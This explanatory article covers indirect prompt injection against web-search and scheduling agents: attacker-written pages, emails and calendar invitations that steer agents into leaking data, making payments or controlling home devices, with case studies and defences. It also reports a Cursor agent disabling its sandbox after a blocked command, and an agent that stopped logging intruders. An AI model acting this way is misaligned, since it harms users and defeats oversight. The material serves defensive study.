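# Web-search and scheduling agents: how outside text can steer them, and how to tie each action to the user's request

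## How an agent comes to act on text its user did not write

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until it has finished a task. A tool call is a request by the model to run a function, such as opening a web page or creating a calendar event, with arguments such as an address or a time. Web search and scheduling are two common jobs for agents, and they often go together because people usually have to look something up before making an appointment. Both jobs require the agent to read outside text, which is text that neither its user nor its developer wrote, such as web pages, search snippets, invitations and emails. The agent then acts with its user's permissions, so a stranger who can get text in front of it may be able to influence what it does in the user's name.

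Two requests serve as running examples. Request A is "Find a dentist near my office that is open on Thursday morning and put an appointment in my calendar". The agent needs outside text for this, because dentists publish their opening hours on the web, and it must write to the calendar to add the appointment. Request B is "What meetings do I have on Tuesday?" The agent can answer this by reading the calendar, without writing anything to it.

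### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A search or calendar agent can work the same way. The agent program assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model as tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, and the model replies with more tokens. The reply is either a tool call or a final message to the user, which ends the cycle. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

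For request A the rounds might go like this:

1. The model asks for a search for dentists near the office. The program runs the search and adds the snippets to the prompt.
2. The model picks a clinic and asks for its page. The program adds the text of the page.
3. The model asks for Thursday's calendar entries, to find a free slot. The program adds them, including any invitations that other people wrote.
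4. The model asks for a new event at 9:30 on Thursday, with the clinic's address. The program creates the event, and the model tells the user.

The model writes a tool call, and ordinary software runs it. A developer can therefore put an alignment check between these two steps to test whether the call serves the user's request.

Text that enters the prompt tends to stay there. Bolin points out that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and that later turns in the conversation include the earlier messages and tool calls, until the prompt grows so long that Codex replaces it with a condensed version. If the user makes request B right after request A, the clinic's page is still in the prompt when the model answers a question about Tuesday.

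### One stream of text

By the fourth round, the prompt contains text from the developer, the user, the clinic and whoever sent the invitations. The software around the model keeps these sources apart. In Codex, for example, each item is a separate record with a type and, for messages, a role. But the model doesn't receive the records themselves. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single continuous stream of tokens, in which tags that are themselves text mark where the user's words end and a tool's output begins.

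Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which parameterised queries solved. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field, a careless program pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. He contrasted a database engine, which handles instructions and data differently, with a model, which only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can label the data or train the model to give it less weight. David C thinks such measures lower the risk but don't make the model inherently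 distinguish instructions from data.

Ye and colleagues measured how well the model's internal activations preserve the labels. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for different roles, then trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the activations. Because only the tags varied, the classifiers could learn nothing else. The researchers then wrapped real users' messages from 200 conversations in the tag for tool output. The classifiers gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and the tool role at most 20 per cent, so the activations reflected how the text sounded more than how it was tagged.

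The effect also showed in behaviour. In 1,000 simulated attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent when the model registered the planted text least strongly as the user's to 70 per cent when it did so most strongly. The team probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Larger models may separate the roles better, but that can't be assumed from these results.

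### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first people assumed the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions placed in outside text to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. They demonstrated such attacks against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and their own test applications. The attacker needs no access to the model, no contact with the user, and little technical skill.

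Their paper distinguishes passive delivery, where the attacker publishes a page and waits for a search to retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends something, such as an email, to a chosen person. A calendar invitation is also active delivery. An attacker targeting request A has to hope that the agent picks a particular page, while for request B it may be enough to send the user an invitation for Tuesday.

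Security engineers have an older name for a program in this position, the "confused deputy." Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A Tymshare compiler had permission to write in its system directory because it kept usage statistics in a file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

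Every line of the compiler's code was correct. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to express which one it was using for which file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users who want debugging output give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they can't do for the billing file if they hold no capability for it.

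A calendar agent is a deputy of this sort, because its authority comes from the user while the details of what to do come partly from pages and invitations. David C borrows the term but argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" and the risk can only be reduced. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

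Attackers no longer rely on bare commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likens the most effective attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away money or secrets. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack, written as a routine office email about staffing paperwork, that worked half the time in testing. Filtering out such an email is close to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

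OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it caps refunds in software. OpenAI rightly concludes that an agent needs limits that hold even after somebody has fooled it. But the comparison is too generous to the agent, because a support worker can tell a customer's letter from a manager's memo, and measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that a model often cannot make that kind of distinction.

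### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses an analysis from conventional security engineering to find where to place limits. In this analysis, an attack needs both a source, which is a way for a stranger to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that does harm if the stranger controls it.

| Task | Sources | Sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | Pages, search snippets | Fetching a link, sending a message |
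| Scheduling | Invitations, text that others wrote into shared events, emails proposing a time | Creating, changing or sharing an event; sending a message |

An agent that fetches a link also sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain private data. Adding a guest to an event can send that guest the event's contents. David C suggests judging the danger of a set of sinks by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

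Request A needs both columns, because the agent has to read strangers' text and then write to the calendar. A developer therefore cannot make it safe by removing either the source or the sink. Request B also has sources, since other people write invitations, but it needs no sink. If the agent creates an event or sends a message while answering Request B, something has gone wrong, whatever the reason.

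### The instruction hierarchy

The main defence inside the model is the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the parties whose text reaches the model. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed it by analogy with operating systems, in which ordinary programs cannot do everything the system's core can. It ranks system messages from the application's developer highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output (the "assistant" role), and finally tool output. OpenAI has since added a separate developer level between system and user.

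The model learns the ranking from training examples. Wallace and colleagues trained it to answer as though the whole request had come in one place if a lower-ranking instruction fit the higher ones. If the instruction did not fit, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen it. For browsing, they treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. This was a simplification, because some page instructions are harmless, such as their own example of an instruction to click a link for a basketball score. Some are also useful. A clinic may tell patients on its page to use the side entrance on Thursdays, and the user would want that in the calendar event.

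Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule a formal statement. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions of role i allow, counting down from the system message. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that intersection contains anything;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if it is empty.

A lower role can narrow the agent's choices, but it is overridden when no action would satisfy every role. This rule settles conflicts, but it does not obviously cover instructions that add a task without conflicting with the others. Suppose the clinic's page asks the agent to share the user's calendar with an outside address. The agent can do that and also book the dentist, so the rule, read literally, lets the page's instruction stand.

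OpenAI intends a stricter rule. In *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), it says that a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool output. Wallace and colleagues also say that a model should disregard instructions that are merely unrelated to the task. Still, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, separate goals from constraints and find that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no examples in which one goal conflicts with another. Adding such examples improved the two smaller models they tested.

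The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that existing schemes assign privilege by a few role labels fixed in training. For example, a calendar tool returns the user's own notes and a stranger's invitation under the same label.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, against an attacking model that kept revising its attempts. Across 16 benchmarks, the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so these attackers still succeeded about one time in eight. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat. OpenAI also reports that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it gives no figure.

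Models without such training sometimes did much worse. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and found that separating system from user messages did not establish a reliable order of priority, even in simple conflicts over formatting. *IHEval* (2025) tried stating the ranking in the prompt and found no noticeable improvement in models of the time.

The hierarchy is therefore a trained preference. It makes the model less likely to follow instructions on a web page, and a developer should want a model that has it. With a database permission, by contrast, the database engine blocks every forbidden write, however persuasive the text that led to it.

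### Three failures that need different remedies

An agent that handles request A badly may have failed in one of three ways, and they are easy to lump together.

An agent asked to find a dentist may follow an instruction that its user did not write. For example, a clinic's page contains an instruction to share the user's calendar, and the agent shares it. This is indirect prompt injection in the strict sense. Sharing the calendar has nothing to do with finding a dentist, so comparing the agent's call with the user's request has a good chance of exposing the problem.

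The agent may have used a stranger's false detail. If a search snippet gives the wrong opening hours for a clinic, or lists a rival's address under that clinic's name, the agent creates the kind of event the user wanted but with the wrong time or place. The snippet contains no instruction for the instruction hierarchy to rank, and the call does serve the user's request. In request B, the false detail could be a stranger's invitation made to look like a company meeting, which the agent reads out.

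Practitioners do confuse these two. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison accepted a reader's correction that an attack on a coding agent he had written about was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed instructions from the website. He called it a "confused environment attack". A false detail can also appear without an attacker, as when a clinic forgets to update its holiday hours.

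The model may also have misused accurate text, for example by putting the appointment in the wrong week or mixing up two clinics. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that search chatbots were already getting facts wrong without being attacked. Cleaning up the outside text would not have prevented this kind of mistake, but the user might have caught it by checking the event before the agent saved it.

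A wrong address in a calendar entry looks the same whether it came from a web page or the model garbled it. To tell which happened, a developer needs a record of what the agent had read before it called the calendar tool. David C advises developers to consider logging the model's full input and output along with every tool use.

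## Cases in which a web page steered the agent

The reports on the four cases below don't identify any victims. Researchers staged two of the cases on their own servers, and people outside OpenAI demonstrated a third against ChatGPT. The fourth began with a live malicious site, which a security vendor then tested on agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could do no damage.

### A company assistant with web access

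In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an assistant with two tools. One searched an internal knowledge base that held a secret about a fictional Project Alpha, and the other fetched text from websites. The user asked for a summary of a blog post. The post was an excerpt from Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence, to which the researchers had added instructions in white type on a white background. A person would have seen an ordinary article, but the agent also received the instructions.

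When the attack worked, the agent looked up the secret, wrote it into a web address and fetched that address from the researchers' server, which logged the request. The agent had permission to read internal files and open web pages. Opening a page was enough to send the secret out, even though the agent had no tool for sending data. An agent handling request A has similar permissions, since it reads the user's calendar and opens clinics' pages.

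Rall and colleagues tried 1,068 variants of the planted text on each of more than two dozen models. Grok 4, from xAI, leaked the secret in 72.4 per cent of attempts, and the next most vulnerable model did so in 29.1 per cent. Six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Nano, never leaked it. Model size did not predict the leak rate. The team attributes the differences to safeguards such as training, and singles out OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. Several of the attack templates that still worked had been public since 2023.

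The researchers measured these rates on models with no added defences, and they sent the agent straight to their page instead of waiting for it to find the page in a search. They also tried each variant only once, whereas a real attacker can try again. The ranking is also out of date. In 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported a test by Lakera, which belongs to the security vendor Check Point, in which a later xAI model, Grok 4.7, ranked first of 128 but still complied with 8.3 per cent of about 3,000 malicious requests. The two tests differ too much to measure an improvement, but they suggest that a developer should not choose a model from last year's ranking.

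The study involved no product, so there was nothing to patch. Rall and colleagues recommend monitoring agents as they run and checking each action against set rules in a layer between the agent and its tools. Help Net Security's article about the study, *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches*, adds that companies should control which internal sources an agent can reach. For example, an agent that is only summarising a blog post does not need access to information about Project Alpha.

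### Titles and metadata in the Silent Egress test

Many assistants automatically preview any link that comes up in a conversation and add the page's title and description to the prompt. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text alone can steer an agent. ("Egress" means outgoing network traffic.) The researchers, who work at eBay, ran the tests on their own machines with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model.

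In every run, the user asked the agent to summarize a page. The program pasted the page's title, metadata, body text and link text into the prompt, up to 500 characters of each, and one of these contained the planted instructions. The prompt also contained made-up private data, such as an API key (a password that one program uses to access another). The agent could send a web request to any address, so it needed no further permission to leak the key.

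The researchers varied which of the four places held the instructions, whether the link led to the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions were simple or set out a longer procedure meant to attract less notice. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. In 423 of the 480 runs (88 per cent), the agent sent a request to the attacker's server.

| Place of the planted text | Simple instructions | Longer procedure |
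|---|---|---|
| Title | 100% | 83–90% |
| Metadata | 97% | 60–70% |
| Body text | 100% | 77–83% |
| Link text | 100% | 70–83% |

In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless and the data left only through the web request, so a developer who checked only its answers would have missed nearly every leak. In 120 further runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

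Lan and colleagues then tried defences on one of the combinations that had leaked every time. A rule in the system prompt against obeying web content reduced the leak rate to 67 per cent. Tags marking the page as untrusted data made no difference, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models rely more on how a text sounds than on how it is tagged. With both the rule and the tags, the agent still leaked in 57 per cent of runs. A list of permitted sites, enforced by ordinary software, blocked every request, although the researchers had chosen an attacker's address that was clearly not on the list.

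The paper calls its set-up attacker-favourable, so the 88 per cent is not a rate for commercial products. Lan and colleagues suspect that larger models could be more vulnerable, because they follow instructions more reliably. The Augsburg results give little support to this idea, since model size made no clear difference and some widely used models leaked nothing. The finding about harmless answers is more likely to hold for other agents, because an agent's tool calls and final message are separate outputs.

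### An email that read like office work

The third attack arrived by email and was meant to send data out through a web address. According to OpenAI, it worked 50 per cent of the time in testing. The user had asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and to check every source that might have information about the company's process for new employees. Deep research is a mode in which the agent reads many sources before it reports back.

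One of the emails looked like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting the week before. It had a friendly opening and a list of tasks, such as finishing some job descriptions and checking a budget with the finance department. It then asked the assistant to find an employee's name and address in another message in the inbox and submit them to what it presented as a compliance system, and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to do so.

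Almost everything in the email was normal for an office. It named departments and a deadline, and staff who handle personnel files do pass names and addresses to compliance systems. The destination was wrong, but the agent could not tell from the email who was behind it. The user's request was also so broad that looking up an employee's record could pass for part of the research, so a check comparing the action with the request might have let it through.

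The email's claim of authorisation should have counted against it, whatever its tone. A stranger's message cannot give an agent authority over the user's data, so any claim of authorisation in outside text is invalid.

The agent could do harm because it was allowed to both read the whole inbox and open web addresses. OpenAI's remedy, Safe Url, applies when the agent opens an address. It looks for cases in which the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. OpenAI presents Safe Url as a general defence and does not report retesting this attack with it. OpenAI also does not say how many trials the 50 per cent figure is based on.

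### A documentation page that asked for money

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a live site that the security vendor Zscaler found in 2026. The site posed as the documentation for a Python library, and its makers had filled it with keywords to raise its search ranking. Human visitors saw a demand to pay for a developer key. Agents also received off-screen text with steps for paying a small "licence fee" in cryptocurrency.

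Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, told it to help developers with coding problems, and let it decide which tools to use. The agent made a payment with 4 of the 26 models tested, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family. The loss was possible because the agent had a payment tool and could use it without being asked.

These figures come from a vendor's own sandbox. Zscaler also checked the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet, which had received some payments but none for the amount the site demanded, so there is no sign that this page ever took money from a real agent. SC Media mentions no change to any of the four models.

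### How common this is on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of such instructions, had the Gemini model sort the matches by intent, and checked the results by hand. The sorting and checking were necessary because most matches came from articles about prompt injection.

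Google gives no total. It describes pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the harmful attempts looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no base figure, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands.

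Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, supply the missing count, from a slightly older snapshot. With a fourth co-author, they searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two further search services, which index servers that Common Crawl may miss, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The researchers sorted them by purpose, and some have more than one:

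| Purpose | Instructions found |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Most of these instructions stem from a dispute between site owners and the companies whose programs copy their pages. In the Common Crawl part of the count, site operators had planted four out of five instructions on their own sites. The promotional instructions matter most to someone who sends an agent to find a dentist, because they can influence the choice of clinic. Fewer than one in a thousand instructions aimed at theft, the goal of the attacks in the Augsburg study and Silent Egress.

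Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. In 5,200 trials the models followed the planted text 81 times, or 1.6 per cent. The rate reached 8 per cent for small models that received a page as plain text, a format that removes the styling that would have marked a passage as hidden. The low rates for unstripped pages somewhat understate how susceptible the models are, because many runs failed when a long page exceeded the model's input limit. The models only wrote summaries, so the trials did not measure how often an agent would have gone on to act on the instructions.

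Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would probably have missed the office email that fooled ChatGPT. They also could not detect instructions on pages behind a login, or on pages that show them only to AI visitors. The counts are best read as a minimum for crude attacks.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten payloads that the security vendor Forcepoint collected, one of which contained full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Ten examples don't show how common such attacks are. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

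None of these searches establishes that a planted instruction worked on a real user's agent. The claims of real incidents come from vendors. A Check Point director told Clubic about an unnamed company whose agent read security logs. Intruders reportedly put an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, and the agent stopped recording their activity until a second message told it to resume. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security found a malicious instruction file for coding agents on a customer's computer and stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. Forever Security assumes the file came from a website but could not confirm this. The first story is second-hand, and neither has independent confirmation.

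### Signs of steering in a log

As the Silent Egress runs showed, trouble is easier to spot in the agent's tool calls, read in order and compared with the user's request, than in its answer. In the Augsburg study, the user wanted a summary of one page. The agent read the page, searched the company's files for a project the user had not mentioned, and then opened an address the user had not given it. Each call might be harmless on its own, but a request for a summary does not adequately explain the sequence.

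Another sign is that the agent tries again after an action is blocked. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test by Forever Security in which a web page led the agent in Cursor, a coding assistant, to ask to run a command. The user approved the command by pressing one key, but Cursor's sandbox blocked it. The agent then disabled the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026.

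| Sign in the log | Where it occurred | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| After reading a page, the agent looks up private data that the request does not involve | Rall and colleagues | A broad request that really needs both |
| An outgoing address contains text from the user's files, mail or calendar | Rall and colleagues; Lan and colleagues | A search form that puts the user's own words in the address |
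| The agent uses a kind of tool that the request does not call for, such as a payment | SC Media, on Zscaler's test | A step the user would have approved if asked |
| The agent repeats a blocked action with fewer restrictions | Help Net Security, on Cursor | The model working around an obstacle unprompted |

How reliably a sign reveals an attack depends on the agent's task. In Silent Egress, contact with the attacker's server was a perfect indicator, but the agent had no reason to send any requests of its own. An agent looking for a dentist may open twenty unfamiliar sites without being attacked, so its developer would do better to compare the combined contents of all outgoing requests in a run with the private data the agent has read, since a leak can be spread over several requests.

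Khodayari and colleagues found six cases in which a model pointed out a planted instruction and followed it anyway. A log entry showing that the agent noticed an attack is therefore not proof that it resisted.

The log should also keep a copy of each page exactly as the model received it. Reopening the page in a browser often won't reveal the instructions, because 87 per cent of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to a human visitor. Pages also change, and when the team went back in January 2026, about a third of the instructions placed in ordinary page elements were gone.

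A false detail, such as wrong opening hours, leaves none of the signs in the table, because the agent makes the same calls as it would if the page were accurate. The false detail shows up only in the saved pages. Software that the agent cannot control should write the log, since the agent in Check Point's story was able to stop recording the intruders when they told it to.

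## Cases in which a calendar invitation steered the agent

A calendar invitation, unlike a web page, goes to a chosen person, and it often appears in their calendar before they have read it. Gmail, Microsoft Outlook and Apple Mail add invitations automatically as they arrive, according to Digital Trends' *Random meeting and event invites on your calendar*. If a filter then quarantines the email, the calendar entry often remains because most of these filters cannot access the calendar.

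Users can restrict which invitations Google Calendar adds. ConsumerAffairs' *Fake Google Calendar entries give phishing scams a new way* lists the three settings, which add invitations from everyone, only from known senders (contacts, people in the same organisation and people the user has dealt with before), or only after the user has responded to the email.

Email security companies have warned of a sharp rise in malicious calendar invitations, Zorz (2026) reports in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*. One of them, Sublime Security, saw 1,216 per cent more calendar-based attacks in August 2026 than in July. That figure comes from a single vendor and counts scams aimed at people, but an agent that reads the calendar will read the same entries.

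Calendars differ from web pages in two more ways. An invitation stays on the calendar until the user asks about the schedule, which many people do every day, and the attacker can choose the date it appears under. An agent can also write to the calendar, so it can leak private data without opening a web address, by putting the data in an event that other people can open.

### Fourteen scenarios against Gemini

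In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant in its web app, mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In most of their demonstrations, they sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user later asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the calendar, and the title entered the conversation along with the real appointments. Gemini often took the harmful action only after the user's next message, which could be a simple thank-you.

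Gemini's design failed to contain this attack, though it should have. A coordinating model passes tasks to separate agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Only the coordinator can start another agent, and each agent keeps its working context to itself and returns only its output. Because the output of a calendar query includes event titles, the planted text reached the coordinator by a permitted route, and the coordinator had the authority to start the agent that opens the windows.

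The paper sorts its scenarios into five classes and rates the risk of each scenario:

| Class | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning: the planted text affects one conversation | Abusive replies (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning: the assistant stores the text for later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse: the calendar agent misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding events (medium) |
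| Automatic agent invocation: the coordinator starts a different agent | Opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation: the assistant starts another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

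Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 11 of the 14 attacks themselves. For the other three, they argue that phishing would work like their spam demonstration and that a worm could build on their email leak, and they rely on another researcher's earlier attack on Gemini's memory for disinformation. The attacks that started other apps worked only on Android.

An attacker needed the user's email address and a way to get an invitation onto the user's calendar. The setting that admits invitations only from known senders is weaker protection than it seems, because some of the most likely attackers are people the user knows, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend. Google also warns that this setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, and Nassi and colleagues think the warning could discourage people from choosing it.

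### How the risk scores came out so high

The team adapted its method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each scenario gets an impact score and a likelihood score, which a matrix combines into a risk rating.

Impact is the worst result on any of four scales: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Deleting an event counts as minor because the user can easily restore it. Leaking the user's meetings is severe, and leaking emails or live video is critical.

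Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. An attacker with a laptop (3) and a computing degree (2) could strike at any time (3), knowing only the user's email address (2), after less than a day's preparation (3), and would depend on a request that users make often (2). The average is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 upwards is "very likely". Phishing scores 0 on the last factor, because the victim also has to type in personal details, and so it drops to "likely".

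When an attack is very likely, the matrix rates any impact that is at least moderate as high or worse. Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71 per cent, reach that level. The paper reports 73 per cent, which fits 11 of the 15 rows in its results table, where video streaming appears twice.

The figure doesn't measure the share of real attacks that are dangerous, because the researchers chose the scenarios and their likelihood score measures how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone tries it. They also don't report how many attempts each demonstration took. The score is still fairly robust as a judgement about ease, since all ten scenarios would rate high or worse even if one of the six factors were a point lower.

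### Google's defences and the remaining risk

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them that August, after Google had asked for 90 days to prepare defences. In a statement printed in the paper, Google says it deployed three kinds of defence to all users before publication:

- Gemini asks the user to approve potentially risky operations that involve Workspace data (the user's mail, calendar and files), other applications or home devices.
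- Software detects and removes suspicious web addresses.
- A classifier filters out malicious instructions in outside text.

Google tested these internally by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, and says they held up. The statement contains no figures.

The paper also estimates the risk that would remain under the researchers' own proposed defences, not those Google deployed. The researchers propose isolating the agents from one another, limiting how many tools can run in succession, screening inputs and outputs with simple rules, and asking the user to confirm operations that involve outside data. They would also run each request a second time without the outside data and ask the user whenever the two outcomes differ.

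Nassi and colleagues judge that getting past this combination would take advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months. On that basis, they lower six of the scenarios to medium risk, four to low and four to very low. The medium-risk scenarios include the leaks of meetings and emails and the opening of windows.

This estimate is much more sensitive to small scoring changes than the original one. The new likelihood score is (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6, or about 1.17, just below 1.2, where "unlikely" ends. If an attacker needed less than a month instead of several, the score would rise to 1.33 and all six medium risks would become high. The researchers based these scores on reasoning and did not test them by attacking a system with the defences in place.

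### A question about Tuesday

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed another attack on Gemini. According to The Hacker News, the user triggered it by asking whether there were any meetings on Tuesday, which is almost exactly request B. The calendar contained an invitation from the attacker, with instructions in its description. Gemini summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. It then gave the user a harmless answer.

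Miggo says that in many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary. It is unclear how many calendars this applies to, and there is no report of anyone using the attack on a real victim.

In SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Miggo points out that a user could plausibly have made the request in the planted text. People do ask assistants to summarise a day's meetings and create events. The instructions were harmful only because a stranger had written them and Gemini carried them out with the user's permissions. Miggo concludes that defences that look for suspicious patterns are inadequate. Google confirmed and fixed the vulnerability, but neither news report describes the fix.

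### Why the earlier defences may not have stopped it

Neither report dates Miggo's tests, so they may have taken place before Google finished deploying its 2025 defences. If the defences were in place, there is a likely explanation for why each one failed.

Screening web addresses did not stop the leak, because the data left through the calendar itself. The classifier had to recognise malicious text that resembled an ordinary request, the same difficulty OpenAI described with the email about staffing paperwork.

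It is harder to explain why the confirmation step did not stop the attack. Google's statement covers risky operations on Workspace data, and a calendar event is Workspace data, but according to Miggo the user only had to ask the question for the attack to work. Either Google had not classed creating an event as risky, or the request for approval did not appear.

The first explanation seems more plausible, because creating an event looks harmless. Nassi and colleagues had demonstrated it and scored its privacy impact as negligible, assuming that a false event would only send someone to a nonexistent meeting. Miggo used the same operation to leak meetings, which counts as severe on Nassi and colleagues' scale. If the likelihood stayed the same, the rating would rise from medium to very high. The danger of creating an event therefore depends on what the agent writes in it and who can read it,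 so a developer who uses only the tool's name to decide whether to ask the user will get some cases wrong.

Miggo's attack also shows the limits of Google's testing. Rerunning known attacks with variations can show that those attacks no longer work, but it is a weak test for attacks that use a different sink. Attacks can also come through a different source. Nassi and colleagues had warned that assistants that automatically summarise incoming notifications would be exposed, and *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) later reported that message notifications could steer Gemini.

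A defence that ignored the invitation's wording would have been easier here, because Request B needs no sink. Software could have refused to create the new event without judging whether the text was malicious. Later sections cover such checks and the fixed limits on calendar tools.

### An invitation that led to the user's own files

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, fill in forms and follow links while logged in to the user's accounts. *PerplexedBrowser*, by Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, describes an attack on Comet that began when a user asked the agent to accept a meeting. The group used two of its own Google accounts, one as the attacker and the other as the victim.

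The invitation was for a job interview and included believable names, an agenda and a time. Further down, where a person skimming it was unlikely to look, instructions directed Comet to an outside website. That site directed Comet to the folders on the user's computer. Comet found and opened a file of dummy login details, then sent its contents to the researchers' server by loading a web address that contained them.

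Comet had the same access to the computer as most browsers, which can display local folders if the user types in the right address. This is generally safe because only the user can do it. Comet's agent could also open folders, so whether one was opened depended on how a model interpreted a request. Zenity Labs uses the term "intent collision" for this failure, in which the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan. Here the agent treated searching the user's files as part of accepting a meeting.

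The researchers refined the invitation on their own accounts until it worked reliably with a range of ordinary requests, but they don't publish a success rate. An attacker could test an invitation the same way and then send the target only one, so the defender may not see any failed attempts first.

Zenity (2026) announced the findings in March, together with a second attack that reached the password manager 1Password. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the second attack could take over the user's whole 1Password account. It depended on the user having installed the 1Password extension and left it unlocked, which is a normal way to use a password manager. The agent could then reach the vault because it was working inside the user's own browser session.

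### The block on local files

Zenity Labs reported the file attack to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. Perplexity classified it as critical and issued a first fix on 23 January 2026. Four days later, Zenity Labs found that the agent could still reach the folders through a different form of address. Perplexity issued another patch on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed that it worked on 13 February, 114 days after the report.

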